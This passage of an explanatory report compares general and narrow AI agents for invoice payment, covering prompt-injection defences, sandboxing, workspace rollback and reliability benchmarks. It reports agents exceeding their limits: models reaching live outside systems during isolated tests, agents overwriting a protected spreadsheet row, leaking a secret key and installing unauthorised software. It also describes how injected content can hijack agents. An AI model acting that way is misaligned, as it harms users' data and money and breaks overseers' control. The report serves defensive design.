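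COBRA also can't check anything that doesn't appear in a web request or typed tool call, such as a file that a desktop program saves, an email sent through an ordinary mail program, or a price that a shop displays but does not include in the order. To check the details of a bank payment, it needs an approved description of the bank's payment operation and its fields. An office with such a description could apply Design B's rules to Design A's payments, but it would already have built much of a typed payment tool.

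### Are desktop tasks predictable enough?

Foerster and colleagues conclude that desktop work may be more predictable than people had assumed, because a planner that never saw the screen completed a fair number of tasks. They also found that the choice of planner affected results much more than the choice of vision model. With three very different vision models, the protected agent completed 39, 40 and 41 of 60 tasks in five attempts. With nine different planners, it completed between 4 and 12 of 17. If that pattern holds, better reasoning models should make secure agents more useful without any change to the design.

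The comparison of planners provides weaker support than it appears to. GPT-5 completed the most tasks, 12, but its successor GPT-5.1 completed only six. GPT-5's lead also came entirely from repeated attempts. On the first attempt it completed three tasks, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro completed five each.

The COBRA tests are a better guide because both the protected and unprotected agents had up to five attempts. The tests used 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld that adds typed tools.

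| Model operating the screen | Planner under COBRA | Completed unprotected | Completed with COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | GPT-5 | 85 | 133 |
| OpenCUA-7B | GPT-5 | 86 | 117 |
| OpenCUA-32B | GPT-5 | 111 | 120 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | 152 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 184 | 140 |

The small models did better with COBRA because it gave them a stronger planner. The two strong models, which did their own planning, did worse with it. Sonnet 5 still completed 76% as many tasks with COBRA as without it, which suggests that planning blind loses fewer tasks than it did in the tests on Sonnet 4.5, although the typed tools probably helped. But better models also improve unprotected agents, so better planning may not close the gap. On tasks involving several applications, which most resemble paying invoices, Sonnet 5 completed 34 of 93 without COBRA and only 16 with it.

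The most encouraging result comes from a system that avoids planning clicks. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes Baya, an agent that has typed functions for each website and writes a program before visiting the site. Averaged over three models, Baya completed 77.8% of 581 web tasks, compared with 55.1% for an ordinary agent using only the browser and 66.7% for an ordinary agent using both the browser and the functions. About half of the improvement therefore came from the functions and half from planning ahead. None of 84 attacks influenced Baya with any of the three models, though the test excluded attacks that only corrupt values.

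Baya's results support a forecast by Piet and colleagues, who had examined the same benchmark and judged that a program written in advance could do every task, given a complete set of functions. The sequence of operations in a web task, such as finding a product and adding it to a basket, seems to be fairly predictable. Much of the length of the CaMeL-NOVA plans comes from having to predict what the screen will show as well. But Baya avoids the screen by using functions that the researchers built by hand for each site, and somebody has to update them when the site changes. Baya also took about five and a half minutes and $0.70 per task, compared with one minute and $0.16 for the browser agent.

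Nikolić and colleagues' system lets the planner keep viewing a web page by first covering the untrusted parts, such as comments and adverts. If the planner needs something from a covered area, a quarantined model gives a restricted answer, such as a number or a date, as in Fides. On ten purpose-built websites, agents performed as well as they did without protection, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost, and no injection succeeded in separate attack tests. The guarantee requires an honest site owner and correct labels for every untrusted area. When a model produced the labels, it missed about 7% of the kinds of untrusted element on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. False values can also get through. In the invoice office, nearly the whole invoice would be covered, and the quarantined model could return a fraudster's account number instead of the supplier's because both are valid numbers.

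All these designs have trouble with tasks in which the agent must read something before it knows what to do, and the usual benchmarks contain few such tasks. *Trident* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on 60 tasks that require replanning, and finds that agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan complete far fewer tasks. Both benchmarks use typed tools, so better screen reading would not solve the problem.

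Design B can already handle routine invoices, which don't have this difficulty. The office would choose Design A for the exceptions, such as an invoice without an order number. For those, the agent often has to read an email to find out what to do next, and a plan fixed in advance helps only if the planner foresaw the answer.

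## What a sandbox can isolate, and what it cannot

Even if the office can't predict what Design A's agent will need to do, it can run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach. These limits apply whether or not the agent planned its actions in advance, and they cover the model's own mistakes as well as attacks.

A good sandbox can contain nearly all the damage an agent might do to the machine it runs on, for example by deleting files or installing malicious software. It does much less to contain damage done through logged-in accounts, for example by sending email, altering a hosted database or paying someone, because those actions take effect on other companies' servers.

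### Layers of isolation

The lightest layer consists of process restrictions, which are rules the operating system applies to a single program. On Linux, seccomp limits the system calls a program can make, and SELinux controls which files, devices and network connections it can use. TClone, the workspace-copying system, uses both. Huang and colleagues point out that a browser or editor task rarely needs cloud passwords, private folders or the keys that log in to other machines, so the rules can block the agent's access to them. Process restrictions are easiest to write for a program with few, predictable needs. Design B's invoice reader only has to open a file and return its contents, so the office could deny it almost everything else. A desktop agent's rules have to cover every application it may open, including a browser with network access.

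A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files, processes and network. The programs still share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape the container. Coding agents work well in containers because they mostly need a folder of code, a shell and some installed packages. A desktop agent can also run in a container, but the display software must run there too. Otherwise the windows and clipboard stay on the host, and the container isolates only part of the desktop.

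A virtual machine runs its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor separates it from the host and usually exposes much less to an attacker than a shared kernel does. Any kind of agent can work in a virtual machine, including one that controls a full desktop. The operator can also save a snapshot of the machine and restore it if something goes wrong. However, each virtual machine needs its own memory and disk, and copying one takes time.

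With a cloud desktop, the virtual machine runs on a provider's servers. This protects the clerk's computer and, if the provider blocks connections back to it, the office network. The office has to move its files and applications to the provider, which some offices won't want to do with their accounts. A spare computer gives similar protection, but it costs more and lacks the files and open applications that the clerk works with. With a cloud browser, only the browser runs remotely, so a malicious download lands on the provider's machine. But once the clerk signs in to the bank through that browser, the agent has the same bank session it would have had on the clerk's own computer.

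A separate user account on the computer keeps the agent out of the clerk's files. Microsoft took this approach with the agent workspace it began testing in Windows 11 in late 2025, which gives an agent its own account and desktop session. A separate user account at the bank is more valuable for this office. Many banks let a business create a user who can prepare payments but not release them. An agent signed in as that user can't complete a fraudulent payment, however badly it behaves on the desktop. Both designs can work with such an account, although somebody then has to release the payments.

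Limits on outgoing network traffic mainly protect against theft. A common arrangement sends all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows connections only to listed addresses. Design B's reader needs no network access, and a coding agent may need only a few sites that supply software packages. A research agent that browses the open web can't do its job with a short list. For Design A, the list has to include the bank and the mail provider, and the permitted mail server will deliver a message to anyone. The proxy can stop the agent from contacting an attacker's website, but not from misusing the sites on the list.

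Any of these barriers can fail. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached other organisations' live systems during tests meant to be isolated (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

### The invoice office in a virtual machine

Suppose the office moves Design A into a virtual machine and signs in there to its email, bank and online accounting software. The table compares what a hijacked agent could do, assuming it cannot escape the virtual machine.

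| Harm | Design A on the clerk's computer | Design A in a virtual machine | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files on the clerk's disk | Possible | Only files the office has shared with the virtual machine | No function for it |
| Install malicious software | Possible | Possible, until the office restores a clean snapshot | No function for it |
| Email private correspondence to a stranger | Possible | Possible | No function for it |
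| Change a supplier's bank details in the accounts software | Possible | Possible | No function for it |
| Pay a fraudster | Possible | Possible | Only a listed supplier, up to the limit |

The virtual machine improves only the top two rows. For an office like this one, most of the potential financial loss is in the other rows. A virtual machine would not reduce the £50,000 loss assumed earlier for a successful attack on Design A.

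A virtual machine does help protect accounts indirectly. If the clerk also runs the payroll or reads personal email on the same computer, those sessions stay outside it. But the bank session has to be inside, just as it has to be on the empty desktop once the office uses that desktop for work.

Design B needs a sandbox too. A malicious PDF can exploit a flaw in the software that opens it and run the attacker's own code, which isn't restricted to the model's limited set of functions. The office can limit the damage by running the invoice reader in a container with no network access and no passwords. The reader passes only a supplier, an order number and an amount to a separate payment service, which holds the bank credentials and applies the checks. An attacker who took over the whole container could then only supply false values, and the payment service would still refuse an unlisted supplier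 or an amount above the limit.

Design A is much harder to divide in this way. The office could put the email program and the bank in separate virtual machines, which would stop malicious software from spreading between them. But the agent has to work in both, and whatever it has read in the email stays in its context when it uses the bank. Sandboxing therefore helps more with a narrow agent than with a general one, even though the general agent can do more damage.

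### Copying, rolling back and merging a workspace

People often want an agent to work in their real workspace, with their documents open and their programs set up. TClone tries to make that safer by giving the agent a copy of the live workspace, which the user can throw away. Huang and colleagues keep the whole workspace in a container, display software included, and copy it as follows:

1. The system briefly freezes the container and records which programs are running, how they relate to each other and which files they have open.
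2. It creates a second container and rebuilds the same programs there.
3. The two containers share memory until one of them changes something, at which point it gets its own copy of that piece of memory. The files work similarly.
4. The original resumes, and the system saves a permanent record to disk in the background.

Each copy has its own windows, cursor and clipboard, so the clerk can keep working in the original while the agent works in the copy. The agent can also make further copies to try several approaches at once and keep the one that works. If it damages its copy, the system can return that copy to an earlier version without affecting the others.

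Copying speed matters because an agent that tries several approaches has to copy the workspace repeatedly. The researchers compared TClone with KVM, which runs virtual machines on Linux, and CRIU, which saves a container's programs and restores them elsewhere. Copying with KVM or CRIU took so long that calls to the language model (GPT-5.5) made up less than half the total time. TClone made copies up to 4.9 times as fast as KVM and 3.4 times as fast as CRIU, and completed whole tasks up to 1.9 and 1.5 times as fast, respectively. When the researchers kept 16 copies running at once, copying took about 10 seconds with TClone and more than 50 with CRIU. The copies used about 9 gigabytes of memory with TClone and roughly 14 with CRIU. The tests ran on an ordinary desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory, but TClone requires changes to the Linux kernel.

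When the agent has finished, the user can adopt the agent's entire copy or merge selected parts into the original. Files merge much as they do when two programmers have edited the same code, and a policy or a person determines how to handle conflicts and sensitive locations. Running programs can't be merged, so the system can only replace a program's memory in the original with the memory from the agent's copy.

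In the invoice office, the agent could reconcile a month of supplier statements in a spreadsheet while the clerk works on something else. The clerk could then accept the spreadsheet and discard everything else the agent did, including any software it installed. Even if the agent had deleted half the invoices folder, the clerk would not lose any invoices.

Huang and colleagues state that TClone doesn't roll back emails or payments. The system can restore only what it stores, and once the agent has emailed or paid a supplier, there is a copy of the email on the recipient's mail server and a record of the payment at the bank. Returning the workspace to an earlier version changes neither. The bank may agree to recall a payment, but that is a new transaction, which depends on the bank's cooperation and on the money still being in the supplier's account.

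Rollback can make an account error worse. If the agent pays an invoice and the system then restores the workspace to a version from before the payment, the workspace has no record of the payment. The agent may pay again unless it checks with the bank or the hosted accounts software. Parallel copies create the same danger. TClone closes connections to outside servers when it makes a copy, so each copy has to reconnect, but the copies include the browser's stored logins. Three copies that each try a different way of paying an invoice could pay it three times.

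The researchers therefore propose separate rules for anything that leaves the workspace. A copy could run with restricted network access, the system could hold back outgoing actions until the user has chosen a copy, or a person could approve each action. These policies are sensible, but the experiments measured speed and memory, not these policies. Holding back a payment also requires software that can recognise one. A simple network filter cannot distinguish a request to pay from a request to see the balance, because both are encrypted messages to the same bank, so the office still has to work out what a click will do.

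### What Claude Cowork isolates

Anthropic's Cowork has several degrees of isolation. It now runs tasks in the cloud by default, although some existing desktop users can still run them locally. It can also control the user's screen.

| Mode | What runs in isolation | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud session | The agent loop and any code it runs, in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Connectors, plus the user's folders, browser and screen when the desktop app is open |
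| Local session | Only shell commands and code the agent writes, in a Linux virtual machine | The agent loop, file access, web requests and local plugins |
| Screen control | Nothing on the user's desktop | The applications the user has approved, with their open accounts |

The cloud version provides the strongest isolation. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, each session has its own sandbox, which the system destroys when the session ends. By default, the sandbox can't reach a customer's private network. All its traffic goes through a proxy that it can't reconfigure, and Enterprise customers' sandboxes have no network access by default.

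The tokens that authorise connectors, such as the link to a user's Gmail, never enter the sandbox. Anthropic's servers make the connector calls. Malicious code in the sandbox therefore can't steal a Gmail token and use it elsewhere, but a hijacked agent can still misuse the connector during the session. If the user has allowed the agent to send email without approval, the hijacked agent can send email through the connector, which will use the valid token.

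In the older local version, the virtual machine isolates the code the agent writes, but the agent loop and the software that reads and writes files run directly on the user's computer. A permission check in the application, not the hypervisor, stops the agent from opening other folders. If the virtual machine fails to start, Cowork can still use its file and web tools. Isolating the agent's code is reasonable because newly written code is the least predictable thing on the machine, but a buyer who hears that Cowork "runs in a virtual machine" could easily assume that all of it does.

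Isolation also makes an agent harder for a company to monitor, because the company's security software can't see inside the virtual machine or a cloud session. Anthropic provides other records of the agent's activity, so the company can still review what happened, but it has to rely on Anthropic for records of events its own tools would once have captured.

A cloud session can still act on the user's computer. Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* explains that local files, the user's own Chrome browser and screen control remain available through the desktop app while it is open. Even if the loop that chooses the actions runs in a well-built remote sandbox, it can still click in a browser that is signed in to the user's bank.

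Screen control has the least isolation of all. Anthropic acknowledges in *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* that there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Instead, the product asks for permission before the agent uses each application, blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps by default, and scans for signs of prompt injection. Users can block other applications too. Permission is a coarse control because it covers everything the user can do in an application. It also doesn't stop an approved application from opening an unapproved one. If the agent clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome, even if the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep the agent from seeing that window but can't stop the page from opening.

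Anthropic trains Claude to avoid risky operations such as transferring funds, but warns users not to rely on this as a substitute for blocking sensitive applications. It recommends against giving screen control access to banking apps, and strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts. Design A is thus a use that the maker of one of the leading desktop agents tells its customers to avoid. (Anthropic doesn't yet offer screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans, which many offices would use.)

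### OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025, runs on a machine the user controls and can run shell commands and work with files, email, calendars and other accounts. Users extend it with skills, which are packages of instructions that sometimes include programs. By early 2026, researchers had documented hundreds of malicious skills.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) examines OpenClaw and three similar systems that approach security differently. OpenClaw prioritizes features, while IronClaw gives up some features for stricter controls. Nanobot keeps its code short, which makes it easier to audit but doesn't by itself isolate anything. Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps an existing agent in a secured environment, so developers don't have to rebuild it.

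The researchers found that several of the protections failed even against an attacker with modest abilities. All four systems shared two weaknesses. They put trusted instructions and untrusted content into the same model input, and they check access to files at the same privilege level as they process incoming material. An operating system avoids the second weakness by running its access checks in the kernel, where an ordinary program can't alter them. Without that separation, an attacker who gains control of the part that handles messages may also be able to get around the file checks.

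Written security rules are weaker still. These systems keep many of their instructions in text files, and the researchers note that text the model reads later can override any security guidance in those files. The researchers conclude that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, but that some capabilities remain insecure by design.

The wrapper is the closest of the four approaches to an ordinary sandbox, and it makes sense for a program as large and changeable as OpenClaw. It can protect the host's files even if the agent inside has many vulnerabilities. But people install OpenClaw to handle their email and calendar, which requires working credentials. Withholding them would protect the accounts but remove most of the reason for running the agent.

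### Apple's warning about wide access

A sandbox also cannot protect data outside it once the user gives an application permission to access that data. On a Mac, the broadest such permission is Full Disk Access, which Apple describes as access to all files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari.

In October 2026 Apple announced that it would make Full Disk Access harder to grant. In its statement, which Heer (2026) reproduces in full in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Apple says that the permission exists so that backup programs can work, and that some developers use it in ways that expose everything on a system without the user's full understanding. Apple also cites AI agents as a reason to act, because as they become more capable and autonomous "the risks associated with this level of access will grow substantially". Heer reads the announcement as a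 response to a journalist's disputed claim that Meta's agent Muse had read private messages without permission.

The first changes appeared in November in a test version of macOS 27.3. *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* (Viticci, 2026) describes new controls over granting access and new dialogs that explain the risks.

Apple also has a commercial interest in restricting these agents, since they compete with its own assistant, Siri. Heer doubts that this is Apple's motive but worries about the effect on competitors. Even so, the warning about access is sound. With Full Disk Access, an agent can read mail and messages from a user's accounts without signing in to them, because the disk holds years of downloaded copies.

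Clearer warnings don't narrow the permission. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026) writes as the developer of a spam filter that needs to read the user's mail but not their messages or browsing history. When Tsai described the system in October, an application could not request access to mail alone, and users could not see what an application had done with the access they had granted.

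## Whether narrower agents make fewer mistakes

Even without an attacker, an agent can pay the wrong amount because it misreads a figure, clicks the wrong row or matches an invoice to an old order. A narrow agent can be expected to make fewer such mistakes because it takes fewer steps and doesn't have to navigate a screen, but experiments support this only when someone has already built functions that cover the whole job. There is a stronger case that a narrow agent's mistakes do less damage.

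### Ability and dependability

Developers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It measures what an agent can do. All-k reliability, which papers usually write as pass^k, is the chance that every one of k attempts succeeds, and it is a better guide to whether anyone can depend on the agent. If testers run a task n times and c of the runs succeed, they can estimate both:

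pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

all-k reliability = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose an agent processes the same test invoice six times and gets it right five times. Each of the 15 ways to choose four of the six runs includes at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only five of the 15 leave out the failed run, so all-4 reliability is 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. For payments, pass@k is of little use, because a failed attempt may already have sent the money.

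In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), Agent S3 running GPT-5 completed about 78% of OSWorld tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% all ten times. The paper also reports results for three models, each run three times on every task. The last column below shows the share of tasks each model would complete in all three runs if every task were equally hard and the runs were independent.

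| Model | Average success, single run | All-3 reliability | If all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5 in Agent S3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |

The measured figures are much higher than those in the last column because each agent gets some tasks right almost every time and others almost never. An office can therefore learn which kinds of invoice always fail and give them to a clerk. If failures were scattered at random, somebody would have to check every payment.

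Some of the inconsistency comes from the desktop itself. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to it that were irrelevant to the task, Claude's all-3 reliability fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Removing the randomness from the models' choice of words raised all-3 reliability for two small models but lowered it for a third, from 22.2% to 16.6%.

### Scores on OSWorld and its successor

Newer models do much better on single runs. OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of the same benchmark. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the benchmark's tasks through the screen alone, and the best complete agent system reached 90.2%. The Fable 5 result comes from one run of each task. If 86.0% is its true average, the share of tasks it would complete in all three of three runs could be anywhere between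 64%, if all the tasks are equally hard, and 86%, if each task either always succeeds or always fails.

The original OSWorld tasks take a person about two minutes each. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduces 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must submit an expenses claim using receipts, emails, bank records and an earlier report. In June, the best agent tested, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the workflows. Its partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint it passes, was 54.8%.

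Scores have risen quickly since then. A leaderboard kept by Steel, which provides browsers for AI agents, lists Claude Fable 5.1 with a partial score of 77.9% and a completion rate of 41.7%. Anthropic modified some of the tasks and the grading, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the June ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the model a partial score of 72.6%, at about 40 minutes per task.

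Partial scores are a poor guide for an office that pays bills. An agent that found the invoice, opened the bank's website and filled in everything correctly except the account number would earn most of the points but send the money to the wrong place. Steel also lists Sai, an agent from the company Simular, with a partial score of 73.0%, though it completed only 28.25% of the workflows.

### How errors add up

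Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 fell as the workflows got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on those that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer one.

A simple model of compounding errors predicts a decline of this kind. Suppose each action has a 99% chance of being right, one wrong action ruins the task, and errors are independent. The chance of completing n actions without an error is then:

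0.99^n

If each step has an independent 99% chance of success, a desktop agent that needs 40 screen actions to pay an invoice (Design A) will complete all 40 correctly 67% of the time. If Design B needs five function calls, perhaps because it has to look up more than one order, it will complete all five correctly 95% of the time. To match that over 40 actions, Design A would need to get each action right about 99.87% of the time, or roughly one error in 800 actions.

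The model underestimates success on long tasks if the agent can correct itself. Fixing half of its wrong actions would cut an agent's effective error rate from 1% to 0.5%, and it would then complete 40 actions 82% of the time. But the agents tested on *OSWorld 2.0* devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovery and repair, and they often carried on after noticing a problem. Some errors also can't be fixed once the agent has pressed the bank's confirm button.

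Errors aren't independent either. At a given average error rate, more tasks succeed if the errors are concentrated in a few tasks. The model also assumes that a function call and a click are equally likely to be wrong, although one function call may involve a harder decision than a dozen clicks.

*HybridCUA* (2026) allows a rough check of the formula. It trained the same base model once with only the screen and once with the screen plus a command line. The command line reduced the average number of steps from 22.1 to 14.0 and raised the success rate from 50.4% to 53.6%. If a constant error rate per step explained all the failures, the success rate would have risen to about 65%. Either commands went wrong more often than clicks, or many failures had causes that a shorter route doesn't remove, such as misunderstanding the task. Long workflows also involve more information to keep track of,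 so the decline on OSWorld 2.0 isn't good evidence for the formula.

### The same model with a screen and with functions

In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared agents that worked only through the screen with agents that could also call tools. They built or collected 158 tools, such as one that installs an extension in a code editor, for seven applications. At every step, the agents with tools could choose between calling one and clicking. They ran each configuration three times on 361 OSWorld tasks. The results shown here are averages for a limit of 50 steps.

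| Model | Screen only | Screen and tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.3% |

The tools helped most where the model was bad at using a screen. These models are now old, and the gains may be smaller for current ones. The comparison also doesn't test a narrow agent, because the agents with tools kept the whole desktop and so had wider access than those without.

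In the experiment, the researchers normally showed the model only the tools relevant to the application in use. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 tools at once, its success rate with a limit of 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5%, and it used tools less. A shorter list of tools may therefore help an agent choose better, as well as giving it less power to misuse. But just shuffling the order of the tools changed the result by 2.2 percentage points, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

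*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could use only the screen with agents that could use only a set of ready-made commands for each application. Both groups were given 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same goals, starting conditions and final checks. The researchers told the command group not to edit files directly or write programs to get around gaps in the commands. They tested three models in both groups.

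| Model | Screen only | Commands only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |

The screen agents easily outperformed the command agents, but mostly because the commands were incomplete. The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the checkpoints in the tests. In a sample of 80 failures by the best command agent, GPT-5.5, the researchers attributed 93.8% to missing or faulty commands. After they repaired the commands, GPT-5.5's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, higher than any screen agent's. This is an upper limit, because the researchers used knowledge of what the tests would check to make the repairs. Even with the repaired commands, the agent completed only 41.7% of spreadsheet tasks and 35.3% of web tasks.

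The screen agents failed for different reasons. In 61.3% of the sampled failures, they made a mistake while carrying out a procedure, such as skipping a confirmation. In the rest, they couldn't find the right control. When Zhou and colleagues added step-by-step instructions to 176 tasks, GPT-5.4 finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. A detailed manual for Design A may therefore make the agent faster without making it much more reliable.

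In other comparisons, which kind of agent does better depends on the tasks and the functions available. In *OpenComputer* (2026), screen agents passed more of the 343 desktop tasks than a command-line agent did, though the command-line agent was faster. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) reports that every command-line agent beat every screen agent on 45 phone tasks chosen to suit commands, with a best score of 68.9%. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) gave the same Gemini Flash model the same operations through a screen and through functions. The scores differed by no more than four percentage points in all four competitions, and the model did better with the screen in two.

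That last result suggests that the interface matters less as models improve, provided that both interfaces offer the same operations. The office can build a complete set of functions for routine invoices because it needs only three, but nobody could build one for everything a clerk might do on a desktop. None of these experiments compared an agent built for a single job with a general agent doing that job, so it is reasonable to infer that Design B has an advantage, but these experiments did not measure it.

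### Errors in reading images

A desktop agent has to interpret a picture before almost every action, and even the best models still misread pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate the chance that the model would answer all four versions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total.

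The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew on the stricter measure, with Claude Opus 5.5 going from 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra to 29.4 points behind.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% and miscounted objects in 23%. The share of visual errors was high partly because 58% of the exam's questions had images, so it is fairer to compare scores on question families with and without images. On the 16-answer measure, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% on families without images and 64% to 89% on families with them.

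Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Raising the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high improved its score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions only from 66.8% to 69.9%. If the same holds for screens, more reasoning would do little to stop a desktop agent from misreading them.

In two other benchmarks, models also had trouble with visual tasks that people find easy. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 questions in categories that include reading text and tracking objects. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which tested models available in July, people averaged 96.1% and the best model, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%.

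This is only indirect evidence about desktop agents. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the models answered single questions without tools and never operated a computer. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary screens. Many of the pictures were AI-generated scenes, which don't resemble accounting software. A desktop agent also gets a new screenshot after it acts and may catch its own mistake, although it has to read many more images during a task. Kelly and colleagues propose testing computer use in future work.

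The evidence also counts somewhat against Design B. Its model still has to read invoices, some of them scanned, so a misread total can affect either design. Design B avoids the other visual work, such as finding the right row or button. A clerk would not be a perfect replacement either, since people working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the exam's original questions correctly.

### When the invoice doesn't fit the workflow

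Narrow agents are weakest when something unexpected happens. At best Design B stops, as it does at a credit note, and at worst it processes the new case because it resembles an old one, without anyone noticing. If a supplier has emailed to explain a higher price, a general agent could read the email, search for the agreement and work out what to do.

A purchase-order workflow in OSWorld 2.0 tests this kind of improvisation. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet intact but missed one of the approvals. Design B would also have failed, because it can't read the chat and would have kept applying the old rule. The general agents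 at least had the information they needed, and newer models may well use it better.

Fixing a general agent's plan in advance doesn't give it a narrow agent's consistency. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made three small models follow the same written plan on every run, with no random variation in their output, all-3 reliability rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for one model but hardly changed for the other two. Clearer statements of the goal worked better, raising all-3 reliability from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude. The developer of a narrow agent has to define success precisely to build it, which may explain some of the dependability that people attribute to having fewer functions. The office could write an equally precise goal for Design A.

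Restricting an agent to a short list of functions also does not correct its wrong judgements. An agent may treat two invoices with different numbers as separate bills when one is a corrected copy of the other. If both designs use the same model, both can make this mistake, and Design B will still pass valid arguments to its payment function.

Running an agent three times and taking the majority answer removes occasional slips, but not an error that the agent makes every time. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis that requires them to decide whether to proceed, change course or stop. On 18 tasks that the benchmark labels "divert", 11 of 13 agents never got all the decisions right on all three attempts at a task, and the best agent did so on 11.1% of the tasks.

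### What a mistake costs

Benchmarks usually count a task as failed whether the agent stops and asks for help or sends money to the wrong company, although these outcomes are very different for the office. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends separately reporting how often errors occur, how serious they are, and how often safeguards block a prohibited action.

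Some mistakes general agents make have nothing to do with the task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, one agent published a project's secret access key along with the project's code. Another filled the computer's disk by downloading 372 megabytes of audio when only about 398 were free, and a third repeatedly shut down an office program and ignored its warnings about unsaved documents. *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents* (Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano, 2026) found that in certain tasks the tested agents installed unauthorised software every time. Design B can't do any of these things through its functions, even if its judgement is poor.

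The comparison is closer for payments because, as Chen and colleagues note in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a function call compresses many steps into one. On the bank's website, Design A passes through a confirmation page where it might see that it has typed £4,000 instead of £400. Design B queues a payment in a single call, so it relies on the code behind that call to reject the error, which the £1,000 limit would do in this case.

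The following figures are invented, but they show how the less successful agent can be cheaper. Design B's mistakes cost less here because each payment is below the limit and goes to a known supplier, who can usually refund it.

| For every 1,000 invoices | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Paid correctly | 990 | 840 |
| Paid wrongly | 10, costing £800 each | 10, costing £100 each |
| Passed to a clerk | None | 150, costing £6 each |
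| **Total cost of errors and handovers** | **£8,000** | **£1,900** |

A benchmark would score Design A at 99% and Design B at 84%, although Design B costs less than a quarter as much.

A limit on each payment doesn't protect against a small mistake the agent repeats. If Design B overlooked a £40 discount on every invoice from one large supplier, no payment would look unusual, but the office would lose £12,000 over 300 invoices. Design A could make the same mistake. A monthly comparison of payments with orders would catch it in either design.

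The result also depends heavily on the cost of handing an invoice to a person. If each exception needed an hour of an accountant's time and cost £60 instead of £6, Design B's total would rise to £10,000, and Design A would be cheaper even though its mistakes cost more.

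## The case for general agents, and narrowing their access for each task

Someone who favours general agents can accept that wide access is risky and still object to the drawbacks of avoiding it, such as handovers to a clerk. Several research groups have looked for ways to keep an agent general while giving it only the permissions that the current task needs.

### What narrow agents cost

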